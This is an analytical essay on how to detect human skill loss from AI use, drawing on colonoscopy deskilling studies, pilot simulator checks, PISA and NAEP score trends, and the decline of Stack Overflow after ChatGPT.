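An experiment designed to detect whether loss of ability accumulates could first test students without AI on specific skills, such as building an argument or weighing conflicting sources. Researchers would then randomly assign whole classes to an assistant that gives answers by default or one that asks students to try first and then offers hints. They could compare these groups even if every student used AI. A smaller group, chosen at random from volunteers willing to go without AI, would give a rough idea of how using either assistant compares with using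 none.

After 6, 12 and 24 months, everyone would take two supervised tests, one immediately after working with AI and another after a week without it. Each test would use new problems of equal difficulty, with a bonus for correct answers on half of them. The table gives invented figures for how far the answers-first group's score might fall below the other group's under three explanations.

| Explanation | Gap immediately after AI use (6, 12, 24 months) | Gap after a week without AI (6, 12, 24 months) |
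|---|---|---|
| Contrast effect only | 6, 6, 6 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Lasting loss that doesn't grow | 9, 9, 9 | 3, 3, 3 |
| Loss that accumulates | 7, 9, 13 | 1, 3, 7 |

A single immediate test couldn't distinguish these explanations. At 12 months, for instance, the last two predict the same gaps, and only earlier and later tests show which loss is growing.

The panel would have to be large. Fan recommends planning for effects of 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations, because everyday AI use varies more than use in a laboratory. By the standard formula, an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.1 standard deviations requires about 1,570 people per group. A baseline test that correlates at 0.7 with the later tests reduces that number to about 800. Assigning whole classes of 25 could raise it to about 1,760 if classmates' scores are slightly correlated (0.05), and allowing for 30% dropout brings it to about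 2,500 per group. If scores vary as much as in Liu and colleagues' second trial, an effect of 0.1 standard deviations is about 3.4 points. A panel of this size would therefore have a good chance of detecting the accumulating loss at 12 months and would almost certainly detect it at 24.

By then both assistants would probably be out of date, so researchers should recruit a new group each year and compare people at the same stage who had used different models.

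The panel could also test whether the loss is reversible. After the two-year tests, researchers would give the answers-first group regular unaided practice and record how long they took to catch up. If they needed a month, schools could fix the problem by setting aside some lessons for unaided work. If they were still behind after a year of practice, schools would have good reason to change how the next class used AI from the start.

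## Can the loss of professional skill be caught at work?

A panel like this would take years to produce results, and its members would know that researchers were testing them. Some professions already record how well their members perform in ordinary work, and colonoscopy has some of the best records. In a colonoscopy, a doctor called an endoscopist passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of procedures in which the endoscopist finds at least one. Patients of endoscopists with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later, so hospitals had good reason to track the rate before AI arrived.

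AI software can now analyse endoscopy video during the procedure and draw a box around anything suspicious. If endoscopists still do some procedures with the software off, those procedures provide a running measure of how well they perform unaided.

### A fall in Poland

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI for colonoscopy in late 2021. The centres were in a trial that turned the AI on for some days and off for others, so their endoscopists kept doing unaided procedures. The 19 endoscopists had an average of almost 28 years' experience, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

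In the three months or so before AI was introduced, they found an adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). In a similar period afterwards, they found one in 145 of the 648 patients they examined without AI (22.4%). After adjustment for differences between the patients, the odds ratio was 0.69 (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.89). The odds are the number of procedures with an adenoma divided by the number without, and a ratio of 1 would mean no change. The rate fell at all four centres. But the average number of advanced adenomas, which are larger or more abnormal, hardly changed, at 0.062 per procedure before AI and 0.063 after.

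The study's main weakness is that it has no comparison group of endoscopists who never received AI, so anything else that changed that winter could explain the fall. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to see more patients from their waiting lists. They performed 795 colonoscopies in the first period and 1,382 in the second, including those done with AI. Rosenbluth, in *¿La IA hace que los médicos se vuelvan peores?*, points out that the endoscopists may have paid less attention to each examination because they were doing so many more. Budzyń and colleagues had no data on how long the endoscopists spent looking, which might have shown whether this happened.

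The patients' median age also fell, from 62 to 59. The endoscopists found adenomas in 35.6% of patients aged 60 or over and 14.8% of younger ones. At those rates, a drop of ten percentage points in the share of older patients would lower the detection rate by about two points, even with no loss of skill. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex, but they could not fully adjust for the reason for the colonoscopy because it was missing from more than a third of the records.

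Some of the fall may also be a return to normal after a lucky autumn. The centre with the highest starting rate, 39.7%, had the largest fall, at 12.1 points. Without that centre, the overall rate would have fallen by 4.5 points, from 24.7% to 20.2%, a change that is not statistically significant. Leaving out the worst result always makes a fall look smaller, so this doesn't refute the finding, but the finding depends heavily on one centre.

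The results with AI are also puzzling. In the second period, the endoscopists found adenomas in 25.3% of the patients they examined with AI, a smaller share than they had found without it in the autumn. Their skill may have fallen by more than the software could make up for, or something else, such as the mix of patients or the workload, may have lowered the second period's rates both with and without AI.

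In *Augmentation or erosion?*, Sánchez (2026) searched the medical literature up to August 2026 and found only one study with direct evidence of skill loss after exposure to AI.

### No clear change in Norway

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a longer study whose comparison was planned in advance. Between November 2021 and June 2025, 13 endoscopists at three Norwegian clinics performed 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. Seven were inexperienced, with 100 to 1,000 previous colonoscopies, and six had done more than 1,000. The table gives the share of procedures in which they found a polyp (a growth of any type) at least 5 mm across.

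| Group | Before AI | With AI | After AI | Odds ratio, after AI compared with before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% | 1.03 (0.79 to 1.34) |
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% | 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12) |

Neither odds ratio differs significantly from 1, so the trial found no clear loss or gain of skill.

The inexperienced group's rise from 31.9% to 36.3% mostly reflects a change in who did the procedures, not learning. Three of the seven doctors did only 14, 17 and 25 colonoscopies in the last phase, and all three had started with below-average rates. Even if every doctor's rate had stayed the same, the group's rate would have risen to 35.8%. The odds ratio of 1.03 takes this into account.

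Those three doctors found polyps in 74 of 299 patients before AI (25%) and in 10 of 56 afterwards (18%). The drop could easily be due to chance, so the trial provides very little evidence about nearly half of its inexperienced doctors.

The odds ratios also don't adjust for changes in the patients. Among the inexperienced doctors' patients, the median age rose from 56 before AI to 61 afterwards, and the share with inflammatory bowel disease fell from 26% to 15%. Doctors found polyps more often in older patients and less often in those with the disease, so both changes could have hidden some loss of skill. The inexperienced doctors were also still learning. Their procedures in the last phase came an average of 17 months after those in the first, and ordinary improvement over that time could have cancelled out a loss.

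The two studies also counted different growths. In Poland, a growth of any size counted if a laboratory confirmed that it was an adenoma. In Norway, a polyp had to be at least 5 mm across, and the doctor judged its size by eye against an instrument. If relying on AI mainly makes doctors overlook tiny growths, the loss would show up in the Polish results but not in the Norwegian ones.

The Polish endoscopists were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped altogether. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may disappear once AI is gone, which would make the harm reversible. But the experienced Norwegians found no more polyps with AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it enough to lose skill.

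Even without these differences, the trial does not rule out a moderate loss. The low end of the interval for the experienced group, 0.76, corresponds to a fall from 28.3% to about 23%. For the inexperienced group, 0.79 corresponds to a fall from 31.9% to 27%. A true loss of three or four percentage points would fit the intervals from both countries.

*Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026) describes a larger group in Japan, where 53 endoscopists did 4,712 colonoscopies over three years, some with AI and some without. In the unaided procedures, endoscopists who started with detection rates of at least 25% kept improving, and the others showed no significant change. This doesn't settle the question either because, as in Norway, three years of ordinary learning could hide a loss of skill.

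### The price of catching a small loss

A small loss requires far more data than a large one. If p₁ is the detection rate in one period and p₂ the rate in the next, the number of procedures needed in each period is about

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

This gives an 80% chance of detecting the change at the usual 5% significance level. The change is squared in the denominator, so detecting a loss half as large takes about four times as many procedures. The table starts from the Polish rate of 28.4%, and the last column assumes that the four centres keep to their autumn pace of 795 procedures every three months, all without AI.

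| Fall in detection rate | Unaided procedures needed per period | Time for the four centres to do them |
|---|---|---|
| To 22.4% (6 points) | 820 | 3 months |
| To 24.4% (4 points) | 1,900 | 7 months |
| To 26.4% (2 points) | 7,800 | 2½ years |
| To 27.4% (1 point) | 31,600 | 10 years |

Monitoring individual doctors is much harder for a hospital. The 19 Polish endoscopists averaged 42 procedures each in three months. At that rate, one of them would need about five years to do 820, and could lose the skill and regain it in that time.

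The Norwegian trial was too small even for its own purpose. Pedersen and colleagues planned for 688 procedures per phase in each group to detect a rise from 30% to 35%, but the sample-size formula gives about 1,375. With 688, they would have had about a 50% chance of detecting that rise. Their experienced group was larger than planned, with over 1,000 procedures per phase, but they still had less than a 20% chance of detecting a two-percentage-point fall in that group.

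Early warning depends on catching small losses. If unaided detection fell by one point a year, the loss would reach two points four years before it reached six. A single clinic couldn't use that lead time, because it would spend most of it collecting data. A national registry that pools hundreds of clinics could collect data on 7,800 unaided procedures much faster, though it would need somewhat more because procedures by the same doctor tend to have similar results.

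A larger sample would not rule out the other explanations. A registry with a million procedures would almost certainly detect a two-point fall, but the whole fall could still be due to younger patients. To tell the explanations apart, the registry would need to record patients' ages and reasons for coming, and compare clinics that had adopted AI with clinics that hadn't, which is only possible until all of them have adopted it.

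### When the AI is always on

Registries can't measure unaided skill if nobody works unaided. *Exploring the influence of endoscopist characteristics and artificial intelligence on adenoma detection* (Zhang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) covers 17,604 colonoscopies from a Chinese hospital, about twelve times as many as the main Polish comparison. But from November 2021, the hospital's staff switched the AI on at the start of every working day. Adenoma detection rose from 27.3% before AI to 29.5% with it. The endoscopists could have become much worse at working without AI, and this rise would have masked the decline.

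Researchers studying colonoscopy in the US veterans' health system had no data on whether endoscopists had used AI in a particular procedure, according to the American Gastroenterological Association's news report *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds*. About three-quarters of the 124 endoscopists surveyed said they used it in more than 80% of their screening and surveillance colonoscopies, so the remaining procedures could have been a useful sample of unaided work if someone had labelled them. Adding a box for AI use to the registry form would fix this, provided that doctors didn't choose the easy cases to do without AI.

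In a letter responding to the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) recommend auditing performance with and without AI separately, and scheduling regular practice with the AI off. They think doctors may be shifting their attention to other parts of the job, and that this is harmless as long as hospitals preserve the skills doctors need when the AI fails.

AI-off procedures may harm some patients. Budzyń and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised the adenoma detection rate by 8.1 percentage points. If that held in ordinary practice, endoscopists would miss an adenoma in about 630 more patients over 7,800 unaided procedures. Most of those adenomas would be small, and many observational studies have found no benefit from AI, so the actual harm may be much smaller. But a hospital would have to explain to patients why it had switched off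 something that might help them.

A possible compromise is for the software to wait a few seconds before drawing its box and record whether the doctor had already reacted. Nobody would lose the benefit of AI, and every procedure would provide data. But people may look less carefully when they know help is coming. Budzyń and colleagues cite a mammography experiment in which readers' own detection got significantly worse when they expected AI support. A delayed box would therefore measure how well doctors look when they expect help, which may be worse than how well they look when they expect none.

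The detection rate may also become a worse measure of good care. *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter about the Japanese study, argues that the rate used to predict cancer prevention because it reflected how thoroughly a doctor inspected the bowel. Software that points out tiny adenomas can raise the rate without making the inspection more thorough. In the Japanese data, endoscopists working without AI found invasive cancer more than twice as often as those working with it, and the letter suggests that AI may distract doctors with trivial growths. This is one interpretation of a non-randomized study, but it is a good reason to count advanced adenomas separately.

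Those are much rarer. The Chinese endoscopists found them in 5.7% of patients before they used AI. Detecting a one-fifth fall in that rate would take about 5,900 procedures per period, compared with about 900 for the same relative fall in the Polish adenoma detection rate.

### How airlines check pilots

Aviation had this problem before medicine did, because autopilots have long done much of the flying on airliners. In their reply to van de Sande and colleagues, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori cite Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016) as evidence that heavy automation has diminished pilots' manual skills. They describe the Polish study in the same reply as hypothesis-generating.

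Haslbeck and Hoermann asked 126 airline pilots to fly an approach to landing by hand in a simulator, and measured how far they strayed from the correct path. Long-haul pilots, who make fewer landings, strayed further than short-haul pilots. Recent practice predicted accuracy better than total flying experience did. The researchers compared different pilots at one point in time, so the long-haul pilots might always have been less accurate. That seems unlikely, because airlines would have little reason to give the larger aircraft to less accurate pilots.

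Airlines can detect a loss of skill before it shows up in accident records, because pilots have to pass regular simulator checks that include flying some manoeuvres by hand. Everyone knows beforehand that pilots who fail have to retrain.

A flight simulator avoids several of the problems with colonoscopy records. Every pilot can face the same crosswind, whereas endoscopists see different patients. Examiners also get a continuous measurement of how far a pilot strays from course, which is more informative than a yes or no for each patient. They can also switch the autopilot off without putting anyone at risk.

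Endoscopists could take a similar test with recorded videos in which experts have already identified every growth. Every clip could contain a growth, so no clips would be wasted on healthy bowels. But the test would cover only part of the skill, because watching a video doesn't test whether the doctor can steer the camera well enough to see behind a fold in the bowel.

Any scheduled test also measures what people can do when they are trying. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that AI makes endoscopists less motivated and less focused when they work without it. If so, an endoscopist might score perfectly on an annual test and still miss growths on a busy afternoon. Routine records can reveal that kind of lapse, but tests need far fewer cases to detect a loss of ability, so a profession should use both if it can.

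### Professions with few records or none

After colonoscopy, breast screening is probably the best place to detect skill loss, because screening programmes can count both the cancers they find and those that appear between screenings. Sánchez describes a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women in which radiologists supported by AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard reading by two radiologists. AI also cut the number of readings by 44%. These results are excellent for patients, but they don't show how well the same radiologists would read scans alone after five years of using AI. Doing fewer readings would also give them less practice.

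Cancer is so rare in screening that a registry would need about 70,000 screenings read without AI in each period to detect a fall from 5 cancers found per 1,000 women to 4. It would be easier to have radiologists record their own verdict on each scan before seeing the AI's, and to mix in some old scans with known answers.

Elsewhere in medicine, researchers have mostly measured how much clinicians worry about losing skills. *Artificial Intelligence-Induced Deskilling in Interventional Pulmonology* is an international survey of how lung specialists perceive the risk. Lenharo (2026), in *Is AI ruining our skills?*, reports a survey of US health-care workers in which 77% of physicians and 70% of nurses worried about losing skills through over-reliance on AI. These figures are a reason to start measuring performance, but they are a poor substitute for it because people often misjudge their own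 reliance.

Companies generally store every change to their code, but these records don't show how much of it a programmer could have written alone. Lenharo's article presents software engineering as a second field where AI is degrading people's abilities. The evidence for this is Shen and Tamkin's trial, as summarised in Qazinform's *AI tools may weaken professional skills over time, studies suggest*. The trial tested whether programmers learned something new, not whether experienced ones lose a skill at work. A company could find out more by having its programmers fix a few known bugs without AI each year.

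Accountants have no equivalent of the adenoma detection rate. Qazinform describes a study of accountants who had relied on automated software for more than a decade. When the software was removed, many had forgotten how to do some routine tasks. Their employer could have found this out years earlier by asking a few of them to do those tasks by hand.

Loss of skill is harder still to catch in law and teaching, since a case can be lost despite excellent advice and a pupil can do well despite poor lessons. Firms and schools would have to write their own exercises to be done without AI, such as finding the flaws in a contract or diagnosing a pupil's mistake, and have people mark them without knowing who did them. They would also have to start soon, because they need baseline results from before people rely on AI.

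## Can national tests reveal a decline and show that AI caused it?

Governments have tested samples of schoolchildren in reading and maths for decades, so they already have baselines for both. Pupils take these tests under supervision and without a chatbot, so AI can't mask a loss of skill. The results are probably the best record of unaided performance across whole populations. They can show that scores have fallen, but it is much harder to work out whether AI or something else caused the fall.

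### Three large surveys

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs the Programme for International Student Assessment (PISA), which tests 15-year-olds in reading, maths and science. Like an opinion poll, it uses a sample. In the latest round, about 760,000 students in 91 countries and economies represented some 33 million, according to the OECD's *International launch of PISA 2025* (2026). Each student tested spends two hours answering questions on a computer at school.

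The US government runs a similar school test, the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP). The OECD's Survey of Adult Skills tests adults at home, and an interviewer stays with them while they solve problems on a tablet. None of the three tests lets people consult a chatbot.

| Survey | Who takes it | How often | Recent results |
|---|---|---|---|
| PISA | 15-year-olds in 91 countries and economies | Usually every three years; next in 2029 | 2025: reading down 14 points since 2022, maths down 9, science steady |
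| NAEP | US pupils in fourth, eighth and twelfth grade | Every two years for reading and maths in the two younger grades | 2024: eighth-grade reading down 2 points since 2022, maths unchanged |
| Survey of Adult Skills | People aged 16 to 65 in 31 countries | About every ten years | 2022–23: literacy flat or lower than a decade earlier in most countries |

PISA and NAEP use different scales, so their points are not the same size. On PISA's scale, the standard deviation within a country is about 100 points, and students of around 15 typically gain about 20 points a year. The OECD's *Student performance in PISA 2025* warns against converting every change into years of schooling, because students learn much faster in some countries than in others.

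The last adult survey began just before ChatGPT's release, so it is a good baseline but can't be used to detect harm until it is repeated. NAEP's 2024 tests came little more than a year after the release. PISA 2025 is the first of these surveys to test people who had been able to use chatbots for more than two years. These are too few readings to check for statistical signs of a tipping point, and even an ordinary trend takes years to establish.

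### The decline started before ChatGPT

Reading scores peaked long before students had chatbots. *Teen reading slumps to worst this century* (Thomas, 2026) reports that the average PISA reading score fell from 501 in 2012 to 466 in 2025. About 14 of those 35 points were lost after 2022, so roughly three-fifths of the fall came earlier. In the United States, the average eighth-grade NAEP reading score fell from 268 in 2013 to 263 in 2019, before the pandemic, and to 258 in 2024.

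AI may still have made the decline faster. The OECD puts the fall in reading scores since 2015 at 28 points, half of it in the first seven years and half in the last three. But the pandemic could also help explain the faster fall, because the students tested in 2025 were about ten when it began, an age when children usually move from basic reading to more demanding texts. If AI were damaging learning in general, it would also be odd for science scores to hold steady while reading fell so far.

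The OECD discusses several causes for the fall in reading scores, but AI is not among them. They include phones, less reading for pleasure, more absence from school, and more class time spent keeping order. The OECD also considers migration, but changes in who attends school do not explain the overall decline. The pandemic's role is unclear. Sweden kept its schools open in the spring of 2020, and its reading score fell by 21 points between 2022 and 2025. Costa Rica closed its schools for around 20 weeks, and its score did not change significantly. School closures therefore can't fully explain the decline, though the pandemic may also have changed habits, such as how often children attend school.

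Bratsberg and Rogeberg (2018) found a good way to narrow down the causes of an earlier decline in Norway. In *Flynn effect and its reversal are both environmentally caused*, they studied scores from the tests of arithmetic, word comprehension and abstract reasoning that Norway gives young men when it assesses them for military service. The scores covered three decades of men, born from 1962 to 1991. They rose until the cohorts born in the mid-1970s and then fell, so the decline began among men who took the test in the 1990s, before people had smartphones or chatbots.

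Bratsberg and Rogeberg found the same rise and fall in scores between brothers as in the whole population. A change in the mix of families, for example through immigration or because less able parents were having more children, could not explain this. Brothers have the same parents, so a man born in 1988 would still have scored about as well as his brother born in 1980. The cause had to be something that changed within families, such as schooling or how boys spent their free time.

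Researchers could use siblings to study AI too, by comparing people who left school before ChatGPT's release with their younger siblings who left after it. They would have to allow for birth order, because younger siblings tend to score slightly lower anyway. The comparison would rule out migration as a cause, but not phones, since younger siblings probably also got phones at an earlier age.

### Students who use AI score lower

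PISA 2025 also included questions about AI. Across OECD countries, 46% of students said they used chatbots at least weekly to help them learn, according to the OECD's *PISA 2025 Results (Volume I)*. Only 14% said they never or almost never used AI for any of the schoolwork that PISA listed.

The Star's *School students who use AI get worse test scores, OECD warns* (2026) reports that students who never or almost never drafted written assignments with AI scored 509 in science, while those who did so almost every day scored 481. That gap is larger than a typical year's progress. Andreas Schleicher, who heads PISA, draws on such results in the OECD's *PISA findings on artificial intelligence use, reading skills and learning* (2026) to say that higher performers tend to be those who don't use AI.

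His statement is accurate but easy to misread, because struggling students have more reason to ask a chatbot to write their essays. The OECD's *Student school life and beyond* cautions that the gap may reflect who adopts AI and how they use it. The pattern also varies with students' purpose in using AI. Those who used it weekly "to help me learn" did about as well as non-users from similar backgrounds, while those who used it for that purpose either more or less often than weekly did worse.

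Non-users tend to come from poorer homes, so family income can't easily explain why they do better, but motivation or earlier attainment might. The questions covered only one point in time, so they can't show whether students' marks fell before or after they started using AI.

A rough calculation suggests that AI did not cause the whole gap. About a fifth of students use AI for schoolwork almost daily. If the same share draft with AI that often, and each loses 28 points as a result, that alone would lower the average science score by 5.6 points. The average fell by about 3 points between 2022 and 2025, too little to distinguish from no change. Either something else raised science scores at the same time, or much of the gap existed before these students used AI.

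### A 12-point fall and an 8-point fall

Comparing changes over time avoids some of these problems. Suppose scores fall by 12 points in regions where many pupils use AI and by 8 points where few do. The 4-point difference between the falls excludes anything that lowered scores equally in both places. Economists call this method difference-in-differences. It also removes any error from one year's test being slightly harder than another's, because pupils in both regions took the same tests.

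The 4-point difference is AI's effect only if scores in both groups would have changed by the same amount without AI. If scores would have fallen by 10 points in the high-adoption regions and 8 in the others anyway, perhaps because pupils in the high-adoption regions also had more phones, AI would account for only 2 of the 4 points. Earlier tests can partly check this. If scores in the high-adoption regions were already falling by 2 points more per round than in the others before ChatGPT, researchers should doubt at least half of the difference.

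Even if scores in both groups would have changed equally without AI, subtracting one decline from the other can underestimate the total harm, because pupils in the low-adoption regions use AI too. Suppose 60% of pupils use it in the high-adoption regions and 20% in the low-adoption regions. A 40-percentage-point difference in use then produces the 4-point difference in scores, which implies that each user loses 10 points on average. AI would account for 6 points of the 12-point decline in the high-adoption regions and 2 points of the 8-point decline in the low-adoption regions. Other causes would account for the remaining 6 points in each.

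PISA 2025 provides a real comparison of this sort. Between 2022 and 2025, reading scores fell by 20 points among advantaged students, who tend to use AI more, and by 4 points among disadvantaged students. The 16-point difference is a reason to investigate further, but it is weak evidence that AI caused the larger decline, because the two groups' scores may already have been changing at different rates. For example, disadvantaged students might have suffered most of their losses from the pandemic by 2022.

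### Bans, outages and cohorts

A better comparison needs pupils whose AI use differs for reasons unrelated to how well they would otherwise perform. Staggered adoption can create such a difference. If a ministry plans to give every school an AI tutor over three years, it can decide by lottery which schools get it first. Pupils would still use other chatbots at home, so this would measure the effect of the tutor rather than of AI in general.

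School bans are less reliable, because schools often introduce them in response to a problem. The OECD found that countries with more phone bans tended to score lower in science, possibly because weaker systems were more likely to adopt them. Bans on AI could mislead researchers in the same way. A ban in class also does little to stop students from using AI for homework.

The timing of a service outage is close to random, which makes outages useful to researchers. If homework marks fall sharply on a night when a popular chatbot is down, pupils were relying on it. But an outage lasting a few hours can't show how years of use have affected their reading, and pupils may just switch to another chatbot. Even Italy's block on ChatGPT in the spring of 2023, which lasted about four weeks, was probably too short to affect national test results.

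Cohort comparisons cover a longer period. Students who took PISA in 2022 grew up without chatbots, those who took it in 2025 had access from about age 12 or 13, and those who take it in 2029 will have had access from about age 9. If AI prevents students from acquiring skills, the 2029 cohort should show the largest effect. But those students were also younger during the pandemic and when schools began banning phones, so researchers would still need to compare heavy and light users within each cohort.

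### What studies have found so far

Strömberg, Lei and Wu followed 26,811 pupils in grades 7 to 12 in China over 30 months for *The Generative AI Learning Penalty*. The pupils began using AI at different times, so the researchers could compare changes in the marks of those who had started with changes in the marks of those who had not. After pupils started using AI, their homework scores rose by 18% and they spent 30% less time on homework, but their scores on monthly closed-book exams fell by 20% within six months. Their scores on high-school and college entrance exams fell by 18% and 24% respectively.

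This looks like a clear case of masking, in which better homework hides worse learning. Teachers could have hidden part of the loss by setting easier exams, but PPC Land's *Students who use AI for homework lose 20% of their exam scores* reports a similar fall of about 23%, or 1.3 standard deviations, in a check that used identical exams across a whole county.

An effect this large is hard to believe. On PISA's scale, 1.3 standard deviations would be about 130 points. If the 46% of OECD students who use chatbots weekly to help them learn each lost that much, average scores would fall by about 60 points, more than four times the actual fall in reading. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, cite a median effect of 0.10 standard deviations across 747 education trials, and in their own trial AI access raised unaided scores. Some of the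 discrepancy may be real, because a monthly exam covers what pupils have just studied and so should show a change sooner than PISA, which tests skills built up over a decade. The Chinese pupils may also have used AI more heavily.

The World Bank's *A Warning Shot for Human Capital* suggests that some pupils may have started using AI after their parents moved away for work, which can itself lower a child's marks. It describes this as a minor factor, because marks almost never fall by 20% among pupils who don't use AI.

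How a study dates AI adoption can also distort its results. The Decoder's *A 26,000-student study shows AI's hidden learning cost* notes that the pupils reported their own adoption dates. A pupil asked to recall when she started using AI might pick the month when school became difficult, and researchers would then blame AI for a decline that had already begun. *Comment on Scientific production in the era of large language models* (2026) shows a similar problem in measuring research output. Its simulation assumed that AI had no effect, yet output appeared to rise after adoption because of how the researchers had dated each scientist's first use.

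Studies of university grades have found much less. *Generative AI Availability, Grades, and Student Satisfaction at a Large University* (Zumel Dumlao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used records of 138,386 students to compare courses before and after ChatGPT's release. The estimated effects on grades were small and depended on whether the researchers treated the pandemic's influence as lasting or temporary. *Measuring Changes in Instructor Class Design and Student Learning* (2026) found that the average grade rose from 2.96 to 3.00.

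Stable grades are weak evidence that students are learning as much as before, because students may have used AI for some of the marked work. But if weak students were using AI to get top marks, test scores from before university should have become worse at predicting grades. Zumel Dumlao and colleagues detected no such change in the courses where AI was most useful.

The most convincing way to separate AI's effect from other possible causes is to compare types of problem instead of types of student. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) analysed 3.2 million interactions on a maths-learning platform over ten years. Students can paste some problems into a chatbot, while others make them work in the platform's own interface, for example by giving them no text to copy. After ChatGPT's release, students spent much less time on the problems that AI could easily do, but not when they were supervised.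 Phones or the pandemic would presumably have affected both kinds of problem, with or without supervision. FutureEd's *From the Field* adds that the change grew steadily for almost three years, though the study has not yet been peer-reviewed.

Time spent measures effort, and a shorter time could partly reflect efficient learning. It is still a promising early-warning indicator, because platforms already record it every day and because, in the MIT model of knowledge collapse, effort falls before the quality of decisions does.

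### What a yearly test could add

National tests cover only some of the abilities that epistemic harm might damage. PISA gives some indication of persistence, because its software records how quickly students answer. According to the OECD, the share of students who read simple sentences hastily and got them wrong rose from about 7% in 2018 to 11% in 2025, and students said they put less effort into the test. However, the OECD's *Trends in reading scores over three PISA cycles* found that scores often fell even more among students who took the reading test first, when they were fresh, than among those who took it second. Students were also less likely than before to give the same answer to every item in a questionnaire, a common sign of inattention. Tiredness therefore seems to explain little of the decline, and it is unclear whether persistence has fallen much.

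PISA also tests some source checking by having students evaluate claims in texts it gives them. It does not show whether they would check an answer they wanted to believe, or look for a better source themselves. Its reading, maths and science tests also do not measure independent judgement, such as whether a student sticks to a correct answer when a chatbot confidently gives a different one. A test could include this situation by having students answer a question, then showing them a prepared chatbot reply with a mistake in it.

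A yearly panel could follow Fan's proposal and link people's scores on tests taken without AI to records of their AI use. The records would show when each person started using AI, and several years of earlier scores would show whether heavy users were already falling behind.

Following the same people also makes small changes much easier to detect. Suppose researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a 4-point difference between two groups' score changes, on a scale with a standard deviation of 100. With new samples each year, they would need about 19,600 people per group each year. If they retest the same people and scores correlate at 0.8 across years, they need about 3,900. Dropout and similarity between scores within the same school would raise these numbers.

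A panel alone would not make heavy and light users comparable, since people would still choose how much AI to use. Panels would be most useful where a lottery decided when each school got AI tools. Researchers could then compare pupils whose schools got the tools early with pupils whose schools got them late, and use the yearly tests to see how soon any difference appeared.

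## What do public forums, encyclopedias and published text reveal?

Public forums and encyclopedias record what people pass on to others every day, while a yearly test measures what people know. Wikipedia opened in 2001 and Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions, opened in 2008, so both have many years of data from before chatbots to compare against.

Contributions might also fall well before anyone notices a shortage of knowledge. A question that goes to a chatbot, like the dishwasher owner's about the error code, adds nothing to the forum, but the forum's old answers stay as useful as before. Similarly, in the MIT model of knowledge collapse, effort falls before decisions get worse.

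### Stack Overflow after ChatGPT

Stack Overflow was shrinking long before ChatGPT. Posts (questions and answers) fell from about 110,000 a week in 2016 to 60,000 in 2022. In the six months after ChatGPT's release they fell to 40,000, a drop that would have taken nearly three years at the earlier rate of decline.

In *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (2024), del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs tried to separate ChatGPT's effect from other causes by comparing Stack Overflow with four forums where they expected ChatGPT to matter less. Two were for mathematics, which the free version of ChatGPT did badly at the time. The others were the Russian-language Stack Overflow and Segmentfault, a Chinese programming forum, because OpenAI did not officially offer ChatGPT in Russia or China. Relative to these forums, posting on Stack Overflow fell by an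 average of 15% over the six months after ChatGPT's release, and by about 25% towards the end. Some people on the comparison forums probably used ChatGPT too, so the true effect may have been larger.

The 25% fall covers both questions and answers, although Kallel and El Louadi describe it as a fall in questions. Questions alone fell by about 10% on average, a change that is not significant at the 5% level, so answers must have fallen more. The fall in answers matters because an unanswered question adds little to general knowledge. *LLMs and Stack Overflow Discussions* (2024) reports a similar pattern from a simple count before and after ChatGPT, with answers down 22% and questions with an answer the asker had accepted down 26%. That count has no comparison forum, so it includes any decline that would have happened without ChatGPT.

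Judging by readers' votes, the quality of posts hardly changed. The share of unpopular posts held steady, and popular questions rose slightly. Votes are a crude measure, though, because they show that readers liked a post, not that it contained anything new. ChatGPT reduced posting by experienced users as well as beginners. People with more than 100 earlier posts wrote about 15% fewer than the comparison forums would predict, people with 1 to 100 wrote about 22% fewer, and first-time posters wrote 8% fewer. The figure for first-time posters is uncertain because another study, by Burtch and colleagues, found a sharp fall among newcomers.

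By May 2024 Stack Overflow was down to about 30,000 posts a week. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues chose not to extend their comparison to that date, because good models had become available in Russia and China and models had improved at maths. Their comparison groups were usable for about six months.

### Harder questions, but fewer of them

*The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tracked 2.3 million Stack Overflow questions about 30 programming languages until November 2025. Three years after ChatGPT's release, the number of questions was about 80% below the level projected from the 2020 to 2022 trend. Projecting two years of data three years ahead is risky, and there was no unaffected forum for comparison. But questions about all 30 languages declined, and a fall this large would be hard to explain as a bad projection.

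The questions that remain are harder. Han and colleagues used an AI model to sort 54,600 questions about Python, a popular programming language, by difficulty. The share of basic questions fell from an average of 33% before ChatGPT to about 7%, while the share of advanced ones rose from 15% to 54%. They conclude that easy knowledge is eroding first while complex knowledge persists.

These are shares of a much smaller total, however. Suppose the trend predicted 1,000 questions in some week, 150 of them advanced, but people asked only 200, of which 54%, or 108, were advanced. The number of advanced questions would have fallen by more than a quarter even though their share more than tripled. This calculation is rough, because the 80% drop covers all 30 languages and Python questions may have fallen further, but it suggests that people are asking fewer questions of every kind.

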